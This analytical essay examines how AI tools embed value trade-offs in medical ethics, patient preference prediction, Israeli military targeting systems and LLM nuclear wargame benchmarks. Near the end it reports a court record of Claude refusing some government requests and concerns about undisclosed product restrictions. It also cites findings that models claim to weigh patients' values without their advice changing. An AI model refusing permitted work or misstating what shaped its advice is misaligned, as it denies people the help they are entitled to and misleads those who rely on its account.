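This is a lenient test, because the physicians' weights for autonomy ranged from 17% to 81%. Some of that range is probably noise. Each physician's profile rests on only 50 answers, and for 14 of the 25 physicians the researchers could not rule out equal weights for all four principles. When the researchers used a statistical model that reduces this noise, eight of the 12 language models each had a probability above 85% of falling outside the physicians' range. The claim that most models resemble an ordinary opinionated doctor therefore depends on the method.

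All 12 models also gave autonomy less weight than the pooled physicians did, and six gave it less than any individual physician. Chandak and colleagues discuss showing clinicians the advice of several models, so that no single set of priorities dominates. That would add some variety, because the models differed from one another about as much as the physicians did. But the models' average weight for autonomy was 16.4%, slightly below that of the physician who valued it least, so a panel of all 12 would still tend to give the patient's wishes less weight than the physicians did.

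It is unclear whether the physicians' standard is the right one. Patients might want their wishes to count for more than doctors allow, or might want firmer guidance, but the study included no panel of patients. Doctors' priorities are a poor substitute for patients' preferences. Chandak and colleagues cite research finding that physicians' beliefs about appropriate treatment explained regional differences in health spending better than patients' preferences did. A model that matched the average doctor perfectly could reproduce this problem.

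The tags are another weakness. Eight physicians retagged the cases without seeing the original tags, and pairs of them agreed on only 59% of tags on average. They mostly disagreed about whether a principle was relevant, and seldom about whether an option promoted or violated it. With the new tags, only six of the 12 models kept the same top principle and only two kept the same full ranking of principles. The order of the models by distance from the physicians changed much less. The finding that GPT-5.2 was unusually far from the physicians is therefore more secure than the finding that it puts beneficence first. OpenAI partly funded the study, although the result was unfavorable to its own model.

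The forced choice also removes much of what doctors do to respect autonomy. A doctor would normally ask what the patient fears, consult the family, or try a treatment for a few days. The cases rule out such options to make the answers comparable. In the baby's case, for instance, a time-limited trial is not feasible. The test therefore does not measure whether a model would have asked good questions. The test without an instruction to choose does not measure this either, because the models still saw a complete case and two ready-made recommendations.

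Finally, the results apply to particular model versions. In July 2026 the researchers repeated the test with GPT-5.6 Sol. Its weight for autonomy was 12%, about twice that of GPT-5.2 and just inside the physicians' range. Its usual recommendation differed from GPT-5.2's in six of the 50 cases, so a clinic that installed the newer version would have changed its advice in about one such dilemma in eight.

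### Letting the patient's values change the advice

A tool could leave treatments unranked until the patient's priorities are known, instead of copying doctors' priorities. As an invented example, suppose that chemotherapy would give a patient 24 more months of life on average, 12 of them with severe side effects. Without it, the patient would live 18 months on average, two of them with severe symptoms. A tool that ranks treatments by length of life always puts chemotherapy first. But if the patient regards a month with severe side effects or symptoms as worth a fraction *q* of a good month, chemotherapy is worth 12 + 12*q* good months and refusing it is worth 16 + 2*q*. Chemotherapy is then better only if *q* is above 0.4, so patients above and below that value should receive different advice.

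In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) tested whether language models adjust their medical advice to a patient's preferences. He gave four models two cases, one about cancer and one about chest discomfort, and added a sentence stating the patient's preferences, such as caring more about quality of life than length of life. Each model made a recommendation and rated how aggressive that recommendation was, from 1 to 5. With no stated preferences, GPT-5.2's ratings averaged 3.5, while those of Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2.

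The models acknowledged the patient's preferences every time, but their ratings moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points, or 13% to 27% of the four-point maximum. (The paper also gives 3% to 7%, apparently because it divides by four twice.) DeepSeek-R1 always moved in the direction the patient's statement implied, while Gemini 3 Pro did so in 62.5% of the relevant trials. A patient's statement moved GPT-5.2 by about 0.6 points on average, less than half the difference between its default and Claude's. On these figures, the hospital's choice of model would affect the advice more than what the patient said.

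The evidence for this is thin. The models rated their own recommendations, so a 3 from one may not mean the same as a 3 from another, and no clinician checked the ratings. A small change can also be correct. Someone with chest discomfort may need the same tests whatever they value, and wanting to be involved in the decision is no reason for milder or more aggressive treatment. Statements about risk and quality of life, which should matter more, changed the ratings more, by just over one point. It is more worrying that a model's statement that it has considered the patient's values is weak evidence that they affected the recommendation.

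Basu tried six prompts on GPT-5.2 to address the problem, but none clearly solved it. Asking the model to list the patient's values first made its ratings slightly less responsive. Asking it to score each treatment against those values and asking it to disclose its own default priorities each raised the number of changes in the expected direction from four in eight to five in eight, which could easily be chance. Giving a model examples of the desired decisions can also backfire. Harvard Magazine reports that when Kohane gave three models samples of his own judgements about which of two patients to treat first, GPT-4's decisions moved closer to his but Claude's moved further away.

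Basu also discusses a proposal for a label, similar to a nutrition label, that would disclose a model's default values. This would help a hospital choose between models, but one figure per model could mislead, because GPT-5.2 rated its advice a full point more aggressive in the heart case than in the cancer case.

Many patients fall ill before they have decided what they value, and they work it out partly by talking to doctors. Basu cites a warning by Allen, Levy and Wilkinson that a language model could steer patients towards certain values during this process. Even a model whose advice fully matched a patient's stated values would then be matching values it had helped to shape.

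A model that adapts easily to patients will also adapt to other parties. In the growth hormone demonstration, the insurer needed only a short instruction to get an argument for its side. A hospital or insurer could give a similar instruction without the patient seeing it. A safer design would let the patient's values change the ranking of treatments but not the description of the evidence, which was the most misleading part of GPT-4's letters. Patients would also need to know who else had instructed the model. Somebody would still have to decide whose values count when a 14-year-old patient wants the injections and his parents do not.

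### Predicting what a patient would have wanted

Some patients cannot state their values. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes a 26-year-old woman, S, who suffers severe brain damage after a cardiac arrest. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on tube feeding. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted.

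In such cases, many countries expect relatives to use substituted judgement, which means choosing what the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* points out that this combines a factual question about what the patient would have decided with the moral claim that doctors should act on the answer. Earp and colleagues report that, in studies where the best treatment was unclear, relatives' guesses about what the patient would have wanted were only slightly better than chance. Many relatives also find the responsibility distressing.

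*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* recounts that in 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a Patient Preference Predictor, a statistical model that would estimate a patient's wishes from a large survey. Respondents would say what treatment they would want in various situations, and the predictor would link their answers to characteristics such as age, sex and religion. For a young woman, S, it might find that most young women like her would refuse tube feeding. Critics object that this disregards her autonomy because it relies on what similar people want and not on her own reasons. The prediction would also be wrong whenever her views were unusual for her group.

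Earp and colleagues propose a personalised version to answer this objection. Developers would fine-tune a language model on text by or about the patient, such as emails, social media posts, medical records and answers to questionnaires about treatment. The model might then predict that S would want to continue tube feeding even though most women like her would not. Ideally she would have given permission beforehand, but otherwise her relatives could give it for her.

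When the researchers wrote the proposal, they knew of no one who had developed or tested such a system. Their main evidence was that fine-tuned models could imitate the writing and arguments of particular academics, but this doesn't show that a model could predict which treatments those academics would want, such as tube feeding. A later reply to critics, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, still discusses what the tool would be like "if realized". *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* notes that research has not yet shown whether AI predicts patients' preferences as well as relatives do.

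The personal data may often contain too little about the patient's treatment wishes. If S had written clearly about tube feeding, her family could read what she wrote. If she left only holiday posts and shopping records, the model would have little evidence of her wishes, and the defaults of the underlying language model would probably fill the gap. ValuePrism suggests that these defaults vary between models and give the patient's wishes less weight than physicians do. The model could then express the developer's priorities in the patient's writing style, and a grieving family would find it hard to tell. The critique *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* rejects the personalised predictor and proposes a different AI tool.

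Relatives could also influence the prediction, because one version of the proposal uses their answers about the patient's likely wishes as training data. In S's case, the husband and the parents would give conflicting answers. Their dispute would then continue as a dispute about the data, and the outcome would depend on how the software weighted each side's answers, which none of them chose.

About 30% of patients unpredictably change their preferences about end-of-life care, according to a review cited in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, so even a perfect copy of someone's earlier views would mislead doctors about some patients. Relatives' predictions have the same problem, so this is a reason to be cautious about all predictions, not just software's. Some patients might also prefer their spouse to decide, even if a computer would guess their wishes more accurately. Earp and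 colleagues want the predictor to estimate such preferences too, but it would be strange to use software to find out whether someone would have accepted a decision based on software.

Earp and colleagues argue that a predictor need only be somewhat more accurate than relatives to be useful. That may be true if it only informs the family's discussion, but doctors can't decide what to do from a prediction alone. Suppose it gave a 70% chance that S would have refused tube feeding. If wrongly ending her life is as bad as wrongly prolonging it, doctors should stop the feeding. If it is nine times as bad, they should stop only when the chance is above 90%. The predictor could try to estimate how S herself would weigh these two mistakes, but if her writing gave no indication, somebody else would have to choose the threshold for her.

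Asking people while they are well avoids much of this guesswork, and *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* argues for digital tools that help them choose for themselves. But most people never write an advance directive, and those who do often fail to anticipate the situation they end up in. A questionnaire at a routine appointment might have recorded what S thought about tube feeding, but at 26 she had little reason to expect anyone would need to know.

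## Military targeting: limits on expected civilian deaths

Doctors try to work out what an unconscious patient would have wanted because the treatment should serve that patient. Commanders, however, attack to serve their own side, and the civilians who may die have no part in the decision. Software that helps commanders find targets therefore depends on answers from people other than those civilians to two questions: how sure a commander must be that a person is a combatant before attacking, and how many civilian deaths to accept for a given military gain.

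The first answer works like the threshold of a hospital alarm. The second is usually a limit on how many civilians an attack is expected to kill. Designers can build these answers into the software, or commanders can put them in the rules for using it. Someone who inspected only the software would miss any answers in the rules.

### What the law requires

Three rules of the law of armed conflict protect civilians from attack. Under distinction, armed forces may attack combatants and military objects but must never aim at civilians. Under proportionality, they must not attack if they expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the military advantage. They must also take feasible precautions to check a target and reduce harm, such as by choosing a different weapon or time. The IDF, Israel's armed forces, notes that commanders judge proportionality on what they know before an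 attack.

None of these rules contains a number. Attackers must treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but the law does not express doubt as a percentage. Proportionality compares civilian lives with military advantage, which have no common unit. The advantage also varies with circumstances, since killing a fighter who is about to launch a rocket achieves more than killing the same fighter asleep at home. A fixed limit would allow some excessive attacks and forbid some lawful ones, so the law relies on judgement in each case. Some attacks would be excessive on any reasonable view, but conscientious commanders can disagree about a wide range of others.

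### What six officers said about Lavender

The best-known account of a targeting tool is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation published with Local Call. It relies mainly on testimony from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who used AI to find targets in Gaza after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, which killed about 1,200 people in Israel.

According to the officers, Lavender analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and rated almost everyone from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. It had learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group. The computer scientist Rainer Rehak identifies the method as positive-unlabelled learning in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview about a paper he wrote with the legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock.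 In this method, the training data contains confirmed examples of one group, here militants, and no labels for anybody else, so the software never learns from a confirmed civilian. A high rating means that someone resembles the known militants, but without further correction it is not the probability that the person is one.

A source who had worked with the data science team said that the confirmed examples of militants in the training data included civil defence workers employed by a Hamas-run ministry. Labelling these workers as militants made the software more likely to select other civilians with similar communication patterns.

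About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred selections and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers act on Lavender's list without examining the reasons for each name. A senior officer, whom the investigation calls B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each person, only to confirm that the person was a man. The army assumed that the militant groups had no women in their military wings, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. This check could not catch what B. described as the most common error, a militant giving his phone to his son, his brother or another man.

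The length of the check was also a choice about risk. At its peak, Lavender marked 37,000 people. Checking each person for 20 seconds would take about 206 hours in total. Checking each for an hour would have taken 220 officers two weeks at 12 hours a day, which is a lot of staff in a war but not impossible.

The 10% error rate is also less informative than it looks. If the sample contained 300 people, the true rate could plausibly have been from 7% to 13%. Affiliation with Hamas, which also runs Gaza's government, is a looser standard than membership of its armed wing. The rate also applied only to the threshold in use at the time. B. said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that a broader definition of a Hamas operative added police officers and civil defence staff.

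Small changes to the threshold matter because nearly everyone in Gaza is a civilian. If 3,700 of the 37,000 names on Lavender's list were wrong, it had wrongly marked only about one in 600 of the residents who didn't belong there. Wrongly marking one in 300 would have added another 3,700 civilians to the list.

### Limits by rank

The officers also described limits on how many civilians the army could kill along with each militant. The investigation compares these limits with figures that General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander in the US campaign against Islamic State, gave a magazine in 2021.

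| Person attacked | Reported limit on civilian deaths |
|---|---|
| Junior militant, before the war | 0 |
| Junior militant, first weeks of the war | 15 or 20, depending on the officer |
| Junior militant, for a time after the first week | 5, later raised |
| Battalion or brigade commander | more than 100 on several occasions |
| Low-level Islamic State commander (US) | typically 0 |
| Osama bin Laden (US) | 30 |

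The officers disagreed about how long the army attacked junior militants in this way. One said it stopped after a week or two, to save bombs. Another said the list of people tracked for attack grew to tens of thousands a few weeks later, and a third said the limit of 20 applied for most of his service. Their accounts may differ because they worked in different units or at different times. Nobody can calculate a death toll from them.

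### The military's denial and later evidence

+972 shared the officers' accounts with the *Guardian* (Fortune, 2024), so the two outlets' reports are not independent. In its reply to the *Guardian*, the IDF denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts who is one. It called the system the officers described "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must verify each target independently. It also said it assesses the expected advantage and civilian harm of each strike individually, and rejected the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

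Part of this denial conflicts with a recorded lecture from 2023. An Israeli colonel who headed a military data science centre described software that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said that the military had used it in 2021. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, adding that people make the final decisions. He did not name Lavender, and the military could have stopped using the software he described before the war. But the lecture is good evidence that Israel had built such a tool and that people set its threshold. Unnamed officers are the source for the 37,000 names, the 10% error rate and the 20-second checks. According to *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026), no independent body has audited the error rate.

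The evidence for the civilian limits is stronger. In December 2024, The New York Times' *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* drew on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials to report that within hours of the October attack, the military allowed strikes on relatively low-level militants to endanger up to 20 civilians. A few strikes on Hamas leaders endangered more than 100 people each. According to Country News, the military acknowledged to the newspaper that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October, but said that it had consistently followed the law. Airwars, in a note of the same title, says that it gave the newspaper data on the effects, including 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people. It is not clear from that count which strikes began with a name from Lavender.

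Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four Israeli digital tools, relying partly on material the military had apparently published online by mistake. It warned that faulty data could lead to attacks on civilians. Soldiers also describe the army's methods in *Naza*, a documentary that won a special jury prize at Venice in September 2026.

TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale* summarises a later investigation by +972 and Local Call. TRT Haber belongs to Turkey's state broadcaster, and its headline calls the Israeli army genocidal, so its summary needs caution. It reports that the army recorded as a terrorist everyone killed after the software marked them. If this is true, the army's records could not show who had been wrongly marked, and new software trained on those records would repeat the mistakes.

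### Which number matters most

Three quantities determine how many civilians such a system would be expected to kill. Let N be the number of people attacked from the list, *e* the share who are really civilians, and *c* the average number of other civilians killed in each attack. If every attack kills the listed person, the expected number of civilian deaths is

N × *e* + N × *c* = N × (*e* + *c*).

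Mistaken identity causes N × *e* × (1 + *c*) of these deaths, because an attack on a wrongly listed person kills both that person and the people nearby without any military gain. The figures in the table are invented.

| People attacked | Error rate | Other civilians killed per attack | Deaths from mistaken identity | All civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 5 | 600 | 5,100 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 5 | 300 | 5,050 |
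| 1,000 | 10% | 2 | 300 | 2,100 |
| 2,000 | 20% | 5 | 2,400 | 10,400 |

Halving the error rate halves the deaths from mistaken identity but barely changes the total. Reducing the other deaths per attack from five to two prevents 3,000 deaths. In the last row, commanders have lowered the threshold to get a longer list, which doubles both the error rate and the number of attacks.

Better software could reduce *e*, but training a model to recognise militants does not determine how many civilian deaths are acceptable. Commanders set that limit, and they can change it overnight without retraining the model. The limit is a maximum, so the average may be much lower, but a stricter limit also stops some attacks. B. said that a limit of five made attacks very difficult, because the army could not bomb a house when the whole family was at home.

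A limit protects people only if the estimate of how many civilians are present is accurate. The New York Times found that the military often relied on a crude statistical model, based mainly on mobile phone use across the wider neighbourhood. If 12 civilians are in a house and the model estimates four, a limit of five would still allow the attack. Commanders who wanted more freedom to attack could keep the official limit and accept a less cautious estimate.

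### What a limit implies about the value of lives

An outsider can turn a limit into an exchange rate, much as with a hospital's alarm threshold. Count each civilian death as a harm of 1, and let B be the military value of killing a junior militant in the same units. If *p* is the probability that the listed person is a militant, an attack is worthwhile on this reckoning when

*p* × B > (1 − *p*) + *c*, which rearranges to B > (1 − *p* + *c*) / *p*.

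Suppose *p* is 90%. A commander who would attack even if 15 other civilians were likely to die must value the militant's death at more than 16.8 civilian lives, or more than 22.3 if 20 were likely to die. A commander who refused to risk even one other civilian must value it at no more than about 1.2. Two armies with the same software and error rates could therefore behave very differently.

This calculation assumes that the commander would approve an attack at the limit. The officers said the army applied the limits to junior militants without weighing each case. If the IDF is right that it assessed every strike individually, commanders may have rejected many attacks below the limit, and the figures would show only the most they might accept. The formula also treats a mistaken identification as one more harm to weigh against the military gain, although under the law no military gain would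 justify deliberately attacking someone known to be a civilian.

The choice of weapon can contain a similar preference. Officers said the army used unguided bombs on junior militants because guided ones were expensive and in short supply. Suppose a guided bomb cost $25,000 more and would spare five civilians. If the army refused to use it, it would be valuing each of their lives at less than $5,000, unless it needed the bomb for something more important. The IDF says that it considers humanitarian factors when choosing munitions, that most of its bombs are guided, and that its aircraft can drop unguided bombs precisely.

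### Could the software protect civilians?

Human analysts also make mistakes. B. said he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. In an Israeli opinion piece summarised by Lebanon24's *من يختار الأهداف في غزة؟*, Amy Neustein argues that people have biases too, and that relying on human checks alone under severe time pressure might have pushed the army towards less precise methods.

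The comparison depends on what the army would have done without the software. If it would have bombed whole neighbourhoods, a list with a 10% error rate might have saved lives. If it would have attacked only the few people analysts had time to investigate, the software made many more attacks possible. The officers' accounts support the second possibility for junior militants, because the army had not routinely tracked them before the war and had reserved attacks on family homes for senior commanders.

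A more accurate tool can still make more mistakes if it proposes many more targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said that analysts once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, while the Gospel, a system that suggests buildings to attack, produced 100 in one day in 2021. These were proposed targets, not attacks. If analysts found 50 targets and got 20% wrong, they would make 10 mistakes, while software that found 5,000 and got only 5% wrong would make 250. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, accepts that AI could make targeting more precise but concludes that Israel used it more for speed than for accuracy. It adds that nobody can fully verify the claims without access to the systems.

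The officers described a program called "Where's Daddy?" that alerted them when a listed man entered his family's home, where he was easiest to find. A program could use the same tracking data to alert them when he left instead, so that they could attack him away from his family. He would be harder to locate and might escape, but the legal duty to take precautions is a reason to consider that option.

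### Matching the tool to a commander

Paté-Cornell uses combat drones as an example of matching a tool to the decision-maker's risk attitude. In her scenario, a US commander faces a fast attack, perhaps by an enemy's autonomous drones. An immediate counterattack may save the commander's forces from devastation, but a short delay may allow diplomacy to prevent a wider war. She argues that if AI guides the commander's own autonomous drones, the commander must be able to watch and stop their attacks according to his or her own preferences. She admits that the ability to stop them could make the system vulnerable and ineffective.

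Matching the tool to the commander's risk attitude does not settle whose deaths it counts. Suppose waiting carries a 20% chance that 500 of the commander's troops die. Counterattacking at once carries a 5% chance of a wider war that kills 1,000 of the commander's troops and 10,000 civilians in the other country.

| | Expected deaths among the commander's troops | Expected deaths in total |
|---|---|---|
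| Wait | 100 | 100 |
| Counterattack at once | 50 | 550 |

A risk-neutral commander counterattacks if they count only their own troops' losses, but waits if they count everyone's. A tool could match either commander's preferences perfectly, and the civilians would have no say in which commander was in charge. Paté-Cornell hopes that commanders' choices may limit destruction on both sides, but her method does not require this.

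There are still reasons to leave the decision with commanders. They answer to their governments and courts, and they cannot ask civilians in a war zone to consent to each attack, since many would refuse. The law is meant to protect those civilians without asking them, but it cannot fully make up for their lack of say while it lets the attacker decide how many deaths are acceptable. A government could at least publish its limits so that legislators and outsiders could challenge them. Armed forces have a serious objection to this, because an enemy who knew the limit could keep more civilians than that near each of its own commanders.

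### Does the United States ban autonomous drones?

The main US policy on autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), does not ban the use of autonomous drones in combat, although Paté-Cornell writes that the United States does not allow it. The directive requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and requires senior approval again before fielding. Some weapons are exempt, including supervised systems that defend bases or crewed ships by attacking objects such as incoming missiles.

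Her statement that the department requires human judgement is closer, but the directive requires only that the people who command or operate a weapon be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when it uses force. A person does not have to approve each attack. The Arms Control Association and Human Rights Watch (2023) both criticised the department for leaving the phrase unclear. Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic points out that the directive also does not apply to the CIA. Tan (2026) adds in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that people still disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon.

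Like Paté-Cornell, the directive focuses on the commander. It requires weapons to complete their attacks in a way that is "consistent with commander and operator intentions", and otherwise to stop or request further instructions. It accounts for civilians' interests by requiring compliance with the law of war, which again raises the question of what counts as excessive harm to civilians.

US policy has since moved further towards autonomy. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing it. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries Bloomberg's report, the new text envisages systems in which AI starts actions while humans monitor them, and states that the speed of future wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also adds material on reducing civilian harm and acknowledges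 serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always involved in critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. So Paté-Cornell's claim may describe what US forces did in 2025, though it misdescribes the rule.

In June, President Trump ordered the armed forces to adopt AI faster, as Weaver (2026) reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*. A presidential memorandum that month gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has replaced the 2023 directive.

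On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered preparations for an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes the command as still a concept. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported in December that the project's leaders had set deadlines for the next steps. If the command goes ahead, the people who write its rules will have to decide how certain an autonomous weapon must be and how many civilian deaths it may risk, because a commander may not have time to decide during an attack.

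## Language models in military crises: the developer's limits and the state's

Armed forces can set a limit on the civilian deaths an autonomous weapon may cause before they use it, but a language model that advises on a crisis usually has no such limit. How readily it recommends force depends on its training, its instructions and the wording of the question. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but a model could still shape the assessments and options those humans see.

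Researchers have used simulated crises to find out what language models recommend. The US Defense Department and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, have gone to court over who may limit the military's use of those models.

### Early wargames

The best-known early study is Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues' *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), in which language models acted for fictional nations. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably. Some entered arms races, which in rare cases led to the use of nuclear weapons.

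In the same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers changed when the scenario did. Newer models have replaced the ones in both studies, but the comparison with experts is still valuable because the two main studies of 2026 had no human participants.

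### Twenty-one nuclear games

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the early Cold War. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself, for a total of 21 games. On every turn, each player predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement.

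The players had 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave each option a value but did not show the values to the models. The values included 0 for returning to the original positions, 125 for signalling that nuclear weapons were under consideration, 450 for a first tactical nuclear strike, 850 for threatening cities and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the software sometimes moved a nuclear-level action up by one to three steps.

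The table shows the share of each model's games in which it reached each level.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Threat against cities or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column is misleading without the details. Gemini's 7% represents one game, in which it deliberately chose all-out war. GPT-5.2's 14% represents two games, in which it chose a final warning and several tactical strikes respectively, and the accident rule escalated both choices to all-out war. In the second game, GPT-5.2 had described its strikes as limited to military targets and avoiding population centres.

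Deadlines made a large difference. Nine games were open-ended, with up to 40 turns, and the other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. GPT-5.2's median peak level was 175 in the open-ended games and 900 in the games with deadlines. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with deadlines. Claude won all six of its open-ended games but only two of six with deadlines. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

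But the deadlines came with different stories, so time pressure may not explain the whole change. In one scenario, the enemy is about to launch a nuclear attack and whoever hesitates "faces total annihilation". In another, defeat means the end of the regime and "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the deadline's effect from the story's.

The rules also rewarded escalation. The side that escalated further gained territory, and territory decided who won. Deaths did not count towards victory. A player that cared only about winning had little reason to make concessions and no reason to spare anyone in the cities.

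### Why a deadline can change a choice

Payne suggests that training gave GPT-5.2 a preference for restraint that time pressure could overcome. But a player with fixed preferences could also behave this way. As an invented example, suppose a losing player counts victory as 1, defeat as 0 and all-out nuclear war as −L. Escalating brings victory with a probability of 50%, all-out war with a probability of 10%, and otherwise defeat. Its expected utility is

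0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × (−L) + 0.4 × 0 = 0.5 − 0.1L.

Early in the game, holding back leaves a 40% chance of winning, which is worth 0.4, so escalating is better only if L is below 1. On the last turn, holding back means certain defeat, worth 0, so escalating is better if L is below 5.

A player with L = 3 would therefore hold back early and escalate at the end, without any change in its dislike of nuclear war or its attitude to risk.

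### The same question asked five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used single questions instead of long games. The researchers come from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B.

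Two experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, of which 76 were about escalation. In those 76, the model had to recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. The researchers varied the country the model was advising and added sentences to some versions, which produced 9,514 prompts. Each model answered every prompt five times, with the options in random order.

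The share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM. Nearly all of these were threats. Every model recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers, and Claude never did.

When a model was asked the same escalation prompt five times, all five answers agreed on only 43% of prompts. On 24% of prompts, the model's answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. For DeepSeek the figure was 42%, so an official who asked it once could get a very different impression from one who asked it five times. Gemini was the most consistent model, but it also recommended nuclear use most often.

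The country a model advised affected its answers more than the added sentences did. Models recommended nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. Some of this difference may reflect real strategy, since Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. The added sentences, which described a threat to the state's survival and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike, raised the rate by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM. They had no significant effect on the other five models.

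An earlier CSIS benchmark, the *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), found a different pattern between countries, with models often recommending less escalation to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. It also covered other kinds of intervention and tested older models, of which Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2 72B escalated most. A defence ministry could not assume that a bias found with one set of models or questions would appear with another.

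Caution in a crisis did not carry over to other nuclear questions either. Claude was among the least forceful models in the escalation scenarios, but it refused to cooperate with arms-control agreements more often than five of the other seven models. The fixed answer options explain some of these refusals. When the researchers allowed "none of the above" in a small sample, models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers, each time offering to cooperate on certain conditions.

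### What the simulations show about risk attitudes

Both 2026 studies tested GPT-5.2, so the same model can be compared in two settings. It used nuclear weapons in every one of Payne's games with a deadline, but recommended their use in under 2% of its answers to Jensen and colleagues. The many chances to use them in each game explain only part of the difference. The deadline games lasted 11 turns on average, and a 2% chance on each turn would lead to nuclear use in only about one game in five. Most of the difference must come from the setting, including the stories, the opponents and the rewards for territory.

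The assigned roles may also have affected the results. Payne gave one leader a moderate tolerance for risk and the other a high one, and told each that the other side's tolerance was moderate or "dangerously high". Claude justified one nuclear threat by citing its "role as aggressor" and the scenario's warning that the opportunity might not return. This may show how well Claude plays an aggressive leader, but it is little evidence of how Claude would advise a cautious one.

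Payne replies that each model played both leaders and kept its own style in both roles. This is good evidence that the models differ from one another, but it does not show how much force any of them would recommend outside the game.

A recommendation to threaten nuclear force, like a decision threshold, does not by itself reveal an attitude to risk, because the model may predict that the enemy will back down. In Payne's games that prediction would usually have been wrong, since opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions. Separating risk tolerance from such a prediction requires choices with stated probabilities and outcomes, as in tests that offer models gambles.

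A deployed adviser would also differ from a simulated leader because it would have its own instructions, documents and tools, and officials could question it or reject its advice. Jensen and colleagues recommend testing each system separately. Their results still matter to a buyer, because the two models' escalation recommendations differed significantly in 27 of the 28 possible pairs.

### Two limits in a contract

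Developers can also limit a model openly, through the terms of supply. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Claude in 2024 in connection with military operations, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In September 2025 the department insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare (The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*).

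Anthropic argued that current models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without human involvement, and that large-scale AI surveillance could threaten Americans' privacy. The department wanted to be certain the software would perform any lawful task when commanders needed it. According to the conservative outlet PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), the court record describes Claude refusing some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence. The two sides had also disagreed over a sensitive military operation overseas. Lawfare also reports a concern that Anthropic might have built undisclosed restrictions into its products.

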